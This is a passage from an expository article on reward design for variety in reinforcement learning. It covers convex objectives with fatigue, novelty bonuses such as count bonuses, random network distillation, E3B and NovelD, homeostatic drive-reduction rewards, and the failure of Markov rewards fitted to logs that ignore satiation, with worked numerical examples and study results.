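Their practical method plans only for the run in progress. Before each move, the program simulates possible continuations 4,000 times. In nine tests of exploration, imitation and resistance to worst-case costs, the method beat the best policy for the average run eight times and tied once. On the small FrozenLake grid, its exploration penalty was 0.40, compared with 0.48 for that policy and 0.51 for random moves. The method needs a simulator, and the tally may become too large when there are many states and actions.

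### Payoffs that fall with use

The economists behind *A Taste for Variety* arrive at a similar objective by a different route. In the model of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, an action with basic payoff u pays (1 − kφ)u, where φ is the share of past periods spent on it and k is the strength of fatigue. If the shares settle down, the average payoff per period is

Σ φ(1 − kφ)u.

This is a concave function of how often the person takes each action, as in convex reinforcement learning. With the payoffs of 1 and 10 from the earlier example, the person should use only the better action if k is 0.45 or less, so mild fatigue produces no variety. At k = 1 the average becomes 11φ(1 − φ), which is highest, at 2.75 per period, when the person divides their time equally between the two actions.

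Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues call a strategy stationary if the share of each action settles down in the long run. A stationary strategy can still require memory, since strict alternation depends on remembering the last action. They prove that a stationary strategy is best for a person who cares about the level their average payoff will eventually stay above. When future payoffs are discounted, they require the person to be sufficiently patient.

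A stationary strategy is not best for someone who cares about the highest level that the average keeps returning to, unless all the actions it uses have the same basic payoff. Suppose k = 1 and the person alternates between the two actions in ever longer blocks, each as long as all the previous blocks combined. The average then swings between about 1.85 and 3.23, so it repeatedly rises above the 2.75 of an equal mix, though it also falls well below it.

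An uneven plan can score higher than an even one when an agent maximises its score over a run of known length. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that the best average over a long finite run approaches the best achievable peak. For example, a plan could spend the first 37% of the run on the poor action and the rest on the good one. The reward is almost nothing at first, but the good action is still fresh when the switch comes, and the average for the whole run is 10/e, or about 3.68. An agent trained on this score would learn to hold off on the good action and then repeat it until the run ends.

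The binge is worthwhile because the model counts choices from the distant past as much as recent ones. The economists also consider a version in which old choices gradually count for less. If their weight fades slowly and the person is patient enough, no plan can do much better than the best steady mix.

### Order and recovery

A score based on shares also ignores order. Suppose the music agent plays five jazz tracks and then five folk tracks. Without discounting, this playlist has an entropy of 0.69, the same as one that alternates between the genres. But the listener values a track at 1 after a change of genre and 0.4 after a repeat, so they get 5.2 from the blocks and 10 from alternation. The designer could include the last genre in the state and score changes of genre, but then an ordinary Markov reward would be enough.

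To avoid storing the full history, Mutti and colleagues suggest keeping a number for each state that rises by 1 with each visit and otherwise fades. This number is almost the same as the satiation level in Liu and colleagues' model of recommendations. But the agent would use it only to decide where to go next. The entropy score would still count an old visit as much as a new one, so it would not reflect recovery.

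Submodular scores can include recovery, because Prajapat and colleagues allow F to depend on when each visit happened. For example, each meal could "cover" the step on which the agent eats and the next two, with the score equal to the number of steps covered. A meal one step after the last would then add 1, a meal two steps after would add 2, and a meal after a longer gap would add 3.

But this score gives the agent no reason to wait. Eating at every step covers one new step per meal, and eating at every third step covers three, so both average 1 per step. No monotone score can penalise an extra meal, whereas with real satiation an extra meal can reduce the value of later meals by more than it adds. On the satiation machine, meals at steps 1, 3 and 5 are worth 9 in total. Adding a meal at step 2 reduces the total to 7.

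## The case that boredom belongs to the learner: novelty bonuses

The proposals so far make variety part of the agent's goal. Some researchers instead treat boredom as part of learning. On their view, an agent should seek out new things because it can learn from them, and its goal need not include variety.

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving artificial agents curiosity and boredom, and by 2010 he had developed the idea into a general theory. The agent is rewarded for learning progress, the amount by which an experience improves its model of the world. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, describe his measure of interestingness as the rate of change of compressibility. An observation is interesting while the agent is still finding shorter ways to describe it. The agent makes no such progress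 on a song it has memorized or on radio static.

Learning progress is one kind of intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates from its own experience. Designers usually multiply such a bonus by a small weight and add it to the task reward.

### Counts and prediction errors

Most bonuses are easier to calculate than learning progress. The simplest depend on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) describes two common versions. One gives a bonus of β/√N(s), where β sets the scale. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the second 0.71, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The other gives 1 for the first visit to a state and nothing afterwards. The paper calls it the salesman reward, because maximising it resembles planning a salesman's route through many cities.

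Plain counts are of little use to a robot whose camera rarely records the same image twice. One alternative is a pseudo-count, which uses similar images the agent has seen to estimate how familiar an image is. Another is prediction error. The agent predicts the next observation ŝ′, observes s′, and receives the bonus ‖s′ − ŝ′‖², the squared distance between the two. The bonus shrinks as the predictions improve.

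Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures novelty without predicting the future. It uses two neural networks. The first, f, has fixed random weights. The second, g, learns to reproduce f's output on the observations the agent encounters. The bonus for an observation s is ‖g(s) − f(s)‖², which is small for familiar observations, because g has been trained on them, and usually large for unfamiliar ones.

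### The noisy TV

Bonuses based on prediction error have a well-known flaw called the noisy TV problem. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows random images. No model can predict the next image, so the error stays high and the agent can earn the bonus forever by watching.

Rewarding learning progress instead of prediction error keeps the agent from fixating on something it can never learn to predict. Suppose the agent's prediction error for a song halves with each hearing, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while its error for the television is always 1. An agent rewarded for error prefers the television after hearing the song once. An agent rewarded for progress receives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 from the song and nothing from the television. Progress is hard to measure, though, because the agent has to compare its model before and after learning, and a few lucky guesses can look like an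 improvement.

The other bonuses depend on what the television shows. If it shows only heads or tails at random, both images soon become familiar, so the bonuses from counts and random network distillation shrink even though the next image is unpredictable. If every image is new, the salesman reward stays at 1 per image.

People seem to respond more to progress than to error. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) discusses experiments in which Geana and colleagues asked participants to predict the next number in a series. In one version, the numbers were completely random between 0 and 100. In another, they came from a bell curve with a fixed average and spread, so participants could learn roughly what to expect. In a third, the experimenters revealed each number in advance. Participants reported more boredom when their prediction errors changed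 less. When they could switch freely, they spent the most time on the bell-curve version, although the version with revealed numbers offered the highest reward.

### New in this run or new ever

A novelty bonus can compare an observation with everything the agent has observed before or only with what it has observed in the current run, or episode. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) study two bonuses of the second kind in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*.

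The first, E3B, describes each observation by a list of features φ. Its bonus is

b = φᵀC⁻¹φ,

where C is the sum of φφᵀ over the earlier observations in the run, plus λ times the identity matrix to keep C invertible. An observation earns a large bonus if its features differ from those already seen. E3B learns the features by working out which action the agent took between two observations. This favours features that the agent's actions affect, and a television that ignores the agent has few of those.

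If the features record only the genre of a track and λ = 1, the bonus is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the genre has already played in this run. Ten jazz tracks earn 2.93 in total, and five jazz tracks with five folk tracks earn 4.57. The order of the tracks doesn't change the total, so this is a submodular score like those in the previous section. When the next run starts, C resets and both genres count as new again.

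The second bonus, NovelD, combines both time scales. Let w(o) be the lifelong novelty of an observation, which NovelD measures by random network distillation. Moving from o to o′ earns

b = max(w(o′) − αw(o), 0)

if this is the first visit to o′ in the run, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, stepping from a familiar hall with w = 0.2 into a strange room with w = 0.9 earns 0.8. Stepping back into the hall earns nothing. Over many runs the room becomes familiar, so NovelD's bonus fades, while E3B's starts afresh every time.

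### Putting the counts in the state

All these bonuses depend on the past, so they are non-Markovian rewards. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that an agent without access to the counts receives a reward that changes for reasons it can't observe, and its best policy may require memory. Yet designers usually combine these bonuses with algorithms made for fixed rewards and memoryless policies.

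Their solution, called SOFE, is state augmentation. The program already stores the counts to calculate the bonus, so it can also pass them to the agent. For E3B, the agent needs the matrix C, and for an entropy bonus based on a bell curve fitted to past states, it needs the curve's mean and variance. The bonus is then a fixed function of the enlarged state.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that SOFE improved exploration with count bonuses, pseudo-counts and entropy bonuses, including in 3D navigation and tasks with image inputs. It also beat earlier methods for stabilising such bonuses. They had guessed that neural networks would generalise across a larger state more easily than they would adapt to a changing reward.

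The enlarged state has the same drawback as a complete history: lifetime counts only rise, so the agent never visits the same enlarged state twice. Random network distillation is even harder to fix, because its memory of the past is stored in the weights of a neural network, which may number in the millions.

### When a bonus changes the goal

A designer who regards novelty as a means to learning wants a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which added rewards guarantee this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

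F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run, the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

provided Φ is bounded. Everything but the first potential cancels, so the returns of all policies from a given starting state change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. This is called potential-based shaping. It can still help, because moving towards a promising state earns a reward immediately.

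Malegaonkar and colleagues note that neither E3B nor NovelD has this form, so either can change the optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent can finish its task at once for a reward of 1, or first spend five steps in new rooms that each give a bonus of 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the detour reduces the task reward to 0.59 but adds 1.23 in bonuses, for a total of 1.82, so the agent should take it. If the bonus measures lifelong novelty, the rooms eventually become familiar and finishing at once is best again, but if the bonus resets every run, the detour remains best.

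When it comes to variety, this is a problem for the view that novelty is only a means. Potential-based shaping cannot make the music agent alternate, because always playing jazz and alternating between genres earn the same Markov reward, and shaping preserves the tie. A bonus that does make alternation the best policy changes the goal, even if the designer calls it an aid to exploration.

### Bonuses and memory

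There is good evidence that novelty bonuses help agents learn. Malegaonkar and colleagues combined E3B and NovelD with five neural networks that have memory and one that has none. In their hardest task, the agent had to follow an invisible path. Each wrong step sent it back to the start, but the path stayed the same, so it could succeed by remembering its mistakes. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded, averaged over ten training runs:

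| Network | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 59% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 4% |

The bonus led agents to explore more of the grid, but only some networks could retain enough of what the agents found. Without memory, the extra exploration made performance worse.

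In a second task, the agent had to look for an object, remember it and later choose the matching side of a junction. Three of the networks did no better than chance without a bonus but succeeded at least 91% of the time with E3B, since remembering one object is easy once the agent has learned to look for it. In a third task, the agent saw ten symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat them in reverse. It could do nothing to find more information, and the bonuses made almost no difference.

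Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed the reward for the invisible path by subtracting 1/128 for each wrong step. The best policy stayed the same, but the success rate of every network without a bonus fell to zero. The agents had learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe. Both bonuses ended this stagnation, even though the NovelD bonus averaged only 0.3 times the penalty.

When the reward was instead 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus and 61% with E3B. This would be expected if novelty is a means to learning, because a bonus helps when the task reward does not teach the agent what it needs to know and can interfere with learning when it does. GatedDeltaNet is an exception, since NovelD raised its success rate from 67% to 82% under the same reward.

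### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with people in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players can collect food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers gave the people no goal and showed them no score. The analysis covered 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, who played for up to 20 minutes. The agents had a million steps each. One group of agents received NovelD's bonus, and another received a bonus called APT for visiting a wide spread of states. A control group of agents received a reward for each achievement in the game.

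Adults explored more than the agents with novelty bonuses by every measure. NovelD agents did about as well as children, except that they covered less of the map. The APT agents had the lowest entropy of the trained agents, although their bonus was meant to increase it. Lidayan and colleagues measured entropy over things the player could directly affect, such as the inventory and the object in front of them, while APT used the full input. They suggest that the agents may have sought meaningless variation, as in the noisy TV problem.

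The study also measured information gain and empowerment. Trying an action in a given situation for the n-th time adds ln(1 + n) − ln(n) to information gain, so the first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Empowerment is the amount of information that a player's choice of action can carry about what happens next. If each of four actions leads with certainty to a different result, empowerment is 2 bits. A player whose actions don't affect a television gets no empowerment from it, however varied its pictures are.

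Adults and children who made more progress in the game had higher entropy and empowerment. More progress went with higher information gain only in adults, and this link is less settled than the others because Lidayan, Du and colleagues did not find it in an earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025).

As people played the game, their information gain per life fell, their entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, and their empowerment rose steadily. People may therefore explore for novelty at first and for control later. But these are correlations, and Lidayan and colleagues did not train any agents to seek empowerment. They also counted how often children stated goals while talking to themselves, such as "I need meat!" Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often reached more achievements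 (a correlation of 0.80), so seeking novelty may be only part of how children explore.

### Rewards that habituate

People also get used to good things, and Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether this could help a learner. Their agents received a weighted sum of three terms:

- r, the ordinary reward
- r − Q(s, a), the reward minus the return the agent has learned to expect from the action
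- r − ρ, the reward minus a fixed aspiration level

The second term represents habituation. Suppose an agent receives only this term, with γ = 0.9, and stays beside food that gives an ordinary reward of 1 per step. Its first reward is 1, but the reward falls to about 0.09 as its expectation rises.

The designers judged the agents only by their ordinary reward. In a small grid with one source of food, the agent did best by finding the food quickly and staying there. Over 2,500 steps, the best agent with the ordinary reward collected 1,322 on average. One that received only the habituation term collected 1,447, and one that received only the comparison with an aspiration level collected 2,097. In a version where the agent moved to a random place after each visit to the food, the totals over 12,500 steps were 383, 385 and 772, in the same order.

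Comparison helped because it worked like a novelty bonus. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives −0.9, so its estimated value falls below zero, the value the agent assigns to squares it has not tried. Habituation achieved little by itself in these simple grids, but Dubey and colleagues report that it supported comparison when food was rarer or changed location. However, agents performed poorly when their aspirations were too high, and when many options were similar, they stayed dissatisfied without doing any better.

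This kind of habituation also lacks the recovery that defines satiation. The expectation Q(s, a) changes only when the agent takes action a in state s again, so a month without the food would not restore any of its appeal.

### Two models of human boredom

Yu and colleagues model boredom as a drive to learn. They compare their algorithm to a thrower and a catcher. The thrower chooses an action and has a model P of where the ball will land, given that action. The catcher has a model Q of where it will land on average, without knowing the action. The catcher's remaining ignorance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), a measure of how far Q is from P. Boredom is the decline of this number as the catcher learns, and the thrower's reward is the size of each decline:

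R = D(P‖Q before learning) − D(P‖Q after learning).

Suppose the ball always lands on the left, and the probability the catcher gives this rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95. The divergence falls from 0.69 to 0.22 and then to 0.05, and the thrower receives the size of each drop, 0.47 and then 0.17. It will soon do better by aiming somewhere else. Yu and colleagues argue that without boredom, an agent that seeks unpredictable outcomes would fixate on a few of them. In their benchmarks, agents with boredom consistently learned better models than other curious agents. They call the boredom part of the algorithm homeostatic, a term from theories of bodily needs, because it drives the catcher towards an equilibrium.

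In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, boredom is an opportunity cost. It signals the value of exploring something else. The full value of an action is Q + VOI, where Q is the reward the agent expects from it and VOI is the value of the information it provides. Algorithms often approximate VOI by

√(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the total number of choices so far and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen option i. If it chose an option 100 times in its first 200 choices, this bonus is 0.33. If it then ignores the option until choice 10,000, the bonus rises to 0.43.

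A neglected option can become worth trying again because its reward may have changed. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1. Another starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at every step with equal probability, whether or not the agent chooses it. Its expected reward stays at 0, but the chance that it gives more than 1 grows the longer the agent ignores it, from 25% after two steps to 31% after four and 40% after sixteen. Eventually it is worth giving up a reward of 1 to check, because the agent can keep choosing the second option if it turns out well and return to the first if not.

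The experiments by Geana and colleagues give some support to both models. In one, participants chose between two uncertain options in a game, knowing that another task would follow. Those who expected a more interesting task found the game more boring, though the game itself was the same. Boredom therefore depends on the alternatives, as the opportunity cost model predicts, and not only on what is left to learn in the current task. But participants could not leave the game early, so exploring more in it could not make the better task start sooner. The number experiment is better explained by a drive to learn. Participants could not have earned more by studying the bell curve than from the version with revealed numbers, but they still spent most of their time on the bell curve.

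### Variety after everything is familiar

A lasting wish for variety is harder to explain with these models. Suppose the music agent receives the count bonus 1/√N for each genre and has played 100 tracks of each. If it then plays another jazz track, the bonus for switching to folk is only about 0.0005 higher than for playing jazz again, while switching is still worth 0.6 more to the listener. The bonus also doesn't depend on how long ago a genre was last played. After 100 jazz tracks and no folk, the agent should play folk for about the next hundred tracks, even though the listener would prefer more switching.

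E3B avoids this problem across runs because it resets at the start of each one. If each run is one evening, the agent will mix genres every evening for as long as it receives the bonus. But the designer has to decide when a run ends, and the listener's appetite may take anywhere from less than an hour to a week to recover.

A learner that forgets can also keep preferring variety. Suppose the music agent is the thrower in the model of Yu and colleagues, and after every track the catcher closes 20% of the gap between its probability for that genre and 1. If the agent plays only jazz, its reward fades to zero. If it alternates jazz and folk, the catcher forgets a little about each genre while the other plays, and the agent's reward settles at 0.22 per track. The agent also averages 0.22 in the long run if it repeatedly plays ten jazz tracks and then ten folk tracks, although the listener's average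 value is only 0.46 with these blocks, compared with 1 when the genres alternate. If the catcher learns more slowly as it gains experience, as a learner in an unchanging world should, the agent's reward for variety fades too.

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, an option can become attractive again without the agent forgetting anything, but only if something about it may have changed. Two familiar albums do not change while they sit on a shelf. Even when there is something to learn, information is worth less as the chances to use it run out, and Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which people explored less when fewer choices remained. Anything the last track of the evening reveals about the listener's tastes has no use that night, yet a listener who has just heard jazz still prefers folk for that track.

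## The case for needs with set points: homeostatic reward

According to homeostatic theories, the listener has a lasting preference for folk after jazz because the jazz has just met a need. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions near preferred levels, called set points. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drive, a pressure that grows as these conditions move away from their set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's idea into a reward for a learning agent.

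### Reward as a fall in drive

The agent's internal state H consists of N variables h₁, …, h_N, each with a set point h*. Its drive is

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m control how steeply drive rises. An outcome that changes the internal state from H to H′ earns the reward

r = D(H) − D(H′).

For example, let hunger be the distance from a single set point, and let D be hunger squared. Hunger starts at 0.8, and each meal lowers it by 0.3 until it reaches zero.

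| Meal | Hunger before | Hunger after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Keramati and Gutkin's own version, the agent can overshoot. The third meal would take it 0.1 past the set point and earn 0.03, and a fourth would earn −0.15. This suits food and heat, where too much does harm, while stopping the deficit at zero suits goods whose surplus is useless but harmless.

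With several needs, the same formula rewards the agent for balancing them. Suppose hunger and thirst are both 0.8, a meal or a drink lowers the matching need by 0.3, and drive is the sum of the two squares. After one meal, a drink earns a reward of 0.39 and another meal only 0.21, so the agent should switch to drinking. With other values of n and m, one need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the first meal earns 0.39 if the agent is not thirsty, but only 0.22 if its thirst is 0.8.

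The reward is Markov only if the agent's state includes its needs, since the same meal in the same kitchen can earn 0.39 or 0.04 depending on those needs. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, describes two ways to include them: the agent can observe all its needs, or it can observe only the strongest one and learn separate action values for each need. The approach is a form of state augmentation, and Ávila Pires and colleagues list it among the uses of their stock.

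### Why total relief has a limit

The rewards in the table add up to 0.64, which is the drive at the start. This is no coincidence. In the sum of rewards over T steps, every drive level between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ D₀.

The inequality holds because drive is never negative. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) proves that discounting does not raise the limit, whatever policy the agent follows. In its experiments, three needs start at 0.5 each and drive is the sum of their squares, so no run can earn more than 0.75 from relief.

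Needs that grow back do not raise the limit either, because the agent receives negative reward as they grow. If hunger returns from 0 to 0.5, the agent loses 0.25 in reward, then regains 0.21 and 0.04 from the next two meals.

If the designer rewarded relief from hunger without penalizing its growth, the agent would have a reason to go hungry. An agent that ate whenever its hunger reached 0.3 would earn 0.09 per meal, or 0.18 for two meals. If it waited until its hunger reached 0.6 and then ate both meals, it would earn 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.36.

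### What discounting changes

Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the drive at the start and end of a run. An agent that is well fed throughout earns no more than one that starves for most of the run and recovers by the end. Averaging the reward per step doesn't help, because over an endless run the average is zero for every policy that keeps drive within bounds.

With γ below 1, the return over an endless run is

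G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, so it maximises its return by minimising the discounted sum of its future drives. Keramati and Gutkin's main theoretical result is that seeking this reward amounts to seeking stability.

Suppose hunger starts at 0 and grows by 0.1 per step, a meal removes 0.3, and γ = 0.9. An agent that eats every third step has a return of −0.017. An agent that skips the first meal but otherwise follows the same schedule stays one meal behind, and its return is −0.135. Both returns are negative because the agents start with no drive to relieve, which makes zero the highest possible return.

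Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future at all. But the argument depends on rewarding a fall in D. If the designer instead subtracts D at every step, the agent has a reason to stay near the set point even without discounting.

The two designs are closely related. In Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, the authors mention a connection to reward shaping, which a rearrangement makes visible:

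D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′.

The first bracket is potential-based shaping with the potential Φ = −D, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The remaining term is a small penalty for drive at each step. The shaping may still speed up learning. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared several homeostatic rewards in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021) and found that the one based on the difference in drive performed best.

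The factor 1 − γ matters when the agent also has another task. At γ = 0.99, hunger that stays at 0.8 reduces the agent's reward by only 0.0064 per step. If the agent had to choose between eating and a task that gives a reward of 0.01 per step forever, it would do the task and stay hungry. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) instead multiplies the deviation by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward, which lets the designer set the importance of the needs directly.

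### The animal evidence

Hull's theory did not easily explain why animals act before they have a need. In one experiment, rats received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. Warming up early temporarily moves the agent away from its set point but prevents a larger deviation later, and the agent takes both deviations into account.

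Another experiment separated the reward of drinking from the relief of thirst. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. Animals that could drink the water pecked the yellow key more and more, then less as their thirst faded. Those with the stomach tube never began pecking it regularly, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

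Keramati and Gutkin explain this with a model in which the brain calculates reward from the effect that the taste and feel of water predict, while thirst falls according to how much water the body receives. An ordinary reinforcement learning model explains only the rise in pecking, and a simple model of homeostasis explains only the fall.

When n > m > 1, their drive function also reproduces the findings that hungrier rats work harder for food and that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, much as thirst reduced the value of the meal above. The model also predicts risk aversion. At a hunger of 0.8, a guaranteed meal that reduces hunger by 0.3 gives a reward of 0.39, while a coin toss between a double portion and nothing gives 0.30 on average.

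Overeating is harder to explain. Reviewers for eLife, the journal that published the theory, objected that obesity and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. Keramati and Gutkin respond by adding a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of need. If drive is the square of the deviation and a meal changes the internal state by K, the bonus has the same effect as moving the set point by T/(2K). With K = 0.3, a bonus of 0.06 moves it by 0.1, and the agent overeats. But the bonus removes the limit on total reward, since every tasty meal adds another T.

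Most of this evidence comes from simulations of already known results, with parameters chosen to fit them. These simulations show that one formula can cover many findings, which is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. The theory does make testable predictions. For example, an animal that is only slightly hungry should value a very large portion less than a moderate one, and animals should respond in a short burst after a sudden cut in portion size.

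### Changing needs, separate learners and robots

In the original theory, the internal state changes only when the agent acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent could reach its set point and never act again. They let needs drift continuously, add fatigue that forces the agent to rest, and show that the equivalence between reward and stability still holds in continuous time. Their agent observes how far it is from each set point and has to learn how its body works.

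When needs affect one another, the best plan can make one of them worse for a while. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues gives the example of a fever, which moves temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system return to normal sooner.

An agent with several needs can have a separate learner for each. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) placed an agent in a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Its four needs grew constantly, so it could not stay in one place. One version of the agent used a single neural network rewarded for reducing the combined drive. The other used four networks, one per need, and chose the action with the highest total value across them.

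The single network did better when it started with a longer period of random moves. The four networks matched or beat the best single network with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that having separate needs made the agent explore, because when hunger determines where the agent goes, the network for thirst also gets experience of new places. This varies the agent's experience without a novelty bonus.

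Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal variable at a value far above its set point. The single network then regulated the other three badly and did not clearly recover, while the four networks handled the change well. The versions differed in their goals as well as their structures, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of structure. With the exponents used, n = 4 and m = 2, needs compete in the combined drive but not when separate values are added. A later study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), connects the design to the old idea that a person consists of "multiple selves".

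Homeostatic reward can also teach an agent to control a body. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot whose two nutrient levels fell steadily. One piece of food offset about 33 seconds of decline in one nutrient. The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for poor posture and force. It had no term for walking, which the robot had to learn to reach food.

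The researchers then compared the robot with animals on unbalanced diets. Some animals get as close as they can to their target for both nutrients. Others eat until the surplus of one equals the shortage of the other, and some regulate only one nutrient. The robot reproduced all three patterns under the same reward formula when the researchers changed how its body processed nutrients. A designer who wants a particular balance therefore has to model how needs change as well as how much they matter. The 2025 review reports that the approach also works in real-world systems.

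### Goods without a set point

Set points represent satiation, recovery and balance with one mechanism. A meal lowers the need, time restores it, and meeting the most pressing need usually earns the largest reward. But an unmet need keeps reducing the agent's reward, and this penalty is too strong for many tastes. If a designer gives a listener separate needs for twenty genres, the agent has to keep meeting all of them. In Liu and colleagues' model of satiation, by contrast, an unplayed song returns to its normal value, and the listener can do without it.

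Novelty fits less easily into homeostatic theory. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending the theory to novelty and social rewards remains a key challenge, and the 2025 review treats curiosity as a complement that can help a homeostatic agent explore. Metoyer models novelty as a need to explore, which grows with time and falls by 0.1 whenever the agent sees a view that is new in the current run. New views therefore regain their appeal after a break, which doesn't happen with a bonus based on lifetime counts. However, the designer has to choose how much novelty is enough.

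Other goods have diminishing returns but no point at which a person has enough. The 2025 review cites a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points for money. But someone who has reached a savings goal of $10,000 would usually still welcome another $5,000, while a homeostatic reward would give the extra money zero or even negative value.

Moving the set point far away creates a different problem. Suppose n apples are worth ln(1 + n), so the fourth apple adds 68% less than the first. If the set point is 100 apples and drive is the squared distance from it, the first apple earns a reward of 199 and the fourth earns 193, a fall of only 3%. A designer could choose a drive function that follows the logarithm more closely, but the total reward would still stop rising at the set point, while the logarithm keeps rising with every apple.

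## What goes wrong when satiation is left out of the reward

A designer can ignore all these proposals and give the agent an ordinary Markov reward, which may seem to work at first. Suppose a music service has logs of playlists that always alternated between jazz and folk, so the listener was never satiated and rated both genres about 1. The designer fits one reward value to each genre and gets 1.01 for jazz and 1.00 for folk. On new alternating playlists, these values predict the ratings almost perfectly.

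An agent trained on the fitted reward plays jazz forever, because 1.01 is more than 1.00. The fitted reward is 1.01 for each jazz track, but the listener gets 0.4 from the second track on.

The same thing can happen with any reward that ignores history. Let r(h, g) be the value of genre g after history h. The fitted value of g is an average over the histories in the logs:

r̂(g) = Σₕ P(h | g, logs) r(h, g).

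When the agent changes the playlist, different histories come before g, so the true average reward for g changes while the estimate r̂(g) stays the same. The error therefore appears only after optimisation has changed what the listener hears, and testing on held-out logs cannot detect it.

Retraining doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent plays 50 jazz tracks on Monday. They average 0.41, so it plays 50 folk tracks on Tuesday, and those average 0.41 too. If the designer then refits each genre's estimated reward to the last day it was played, the listener appears to dislike both.

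The model needs memory, but memory alone is not enough. A model could subtract a penalty c whenever a genre repeats, but the original logs contain no repeats, so every value of c fits them equally well. To estimate c, the service needs logs of some playlists that bore the listener.

### The same comics in a different order

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether order matters to real people. It used bandits, simple reinforcement learning problems in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms. Standard bandit algorithms assume that each arm's average reward is fixed.

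Participants rated 50 comics from five genres on a scale from 1 to 9. One group of 40 saw the genres in rotation, and another group of 38 saw ten comics of one genre, then ten of the next, and so on. Both groups read the same comics. The table shows how much higher the average rating was with rotation:

| Readers | Family | Gag | Conservative politics | Office | Liberal politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
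| All | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Light | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 1.48 |
| Heavy | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.69 | −0.65 | −0.66 |

For all readers together, the differences in the family genre and the two political genres were statistically significant. General tiredness could explain a difference in one genre, since the second group saw each genre at only one stage of the session. It is less likely to explain why the average across all 50 comics was 0.3 points higher with rotation.

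People who read comics daily preferred the blocks in every genre. The subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each, but the pattern is a reason not to add the same satiation penalty for everyone.

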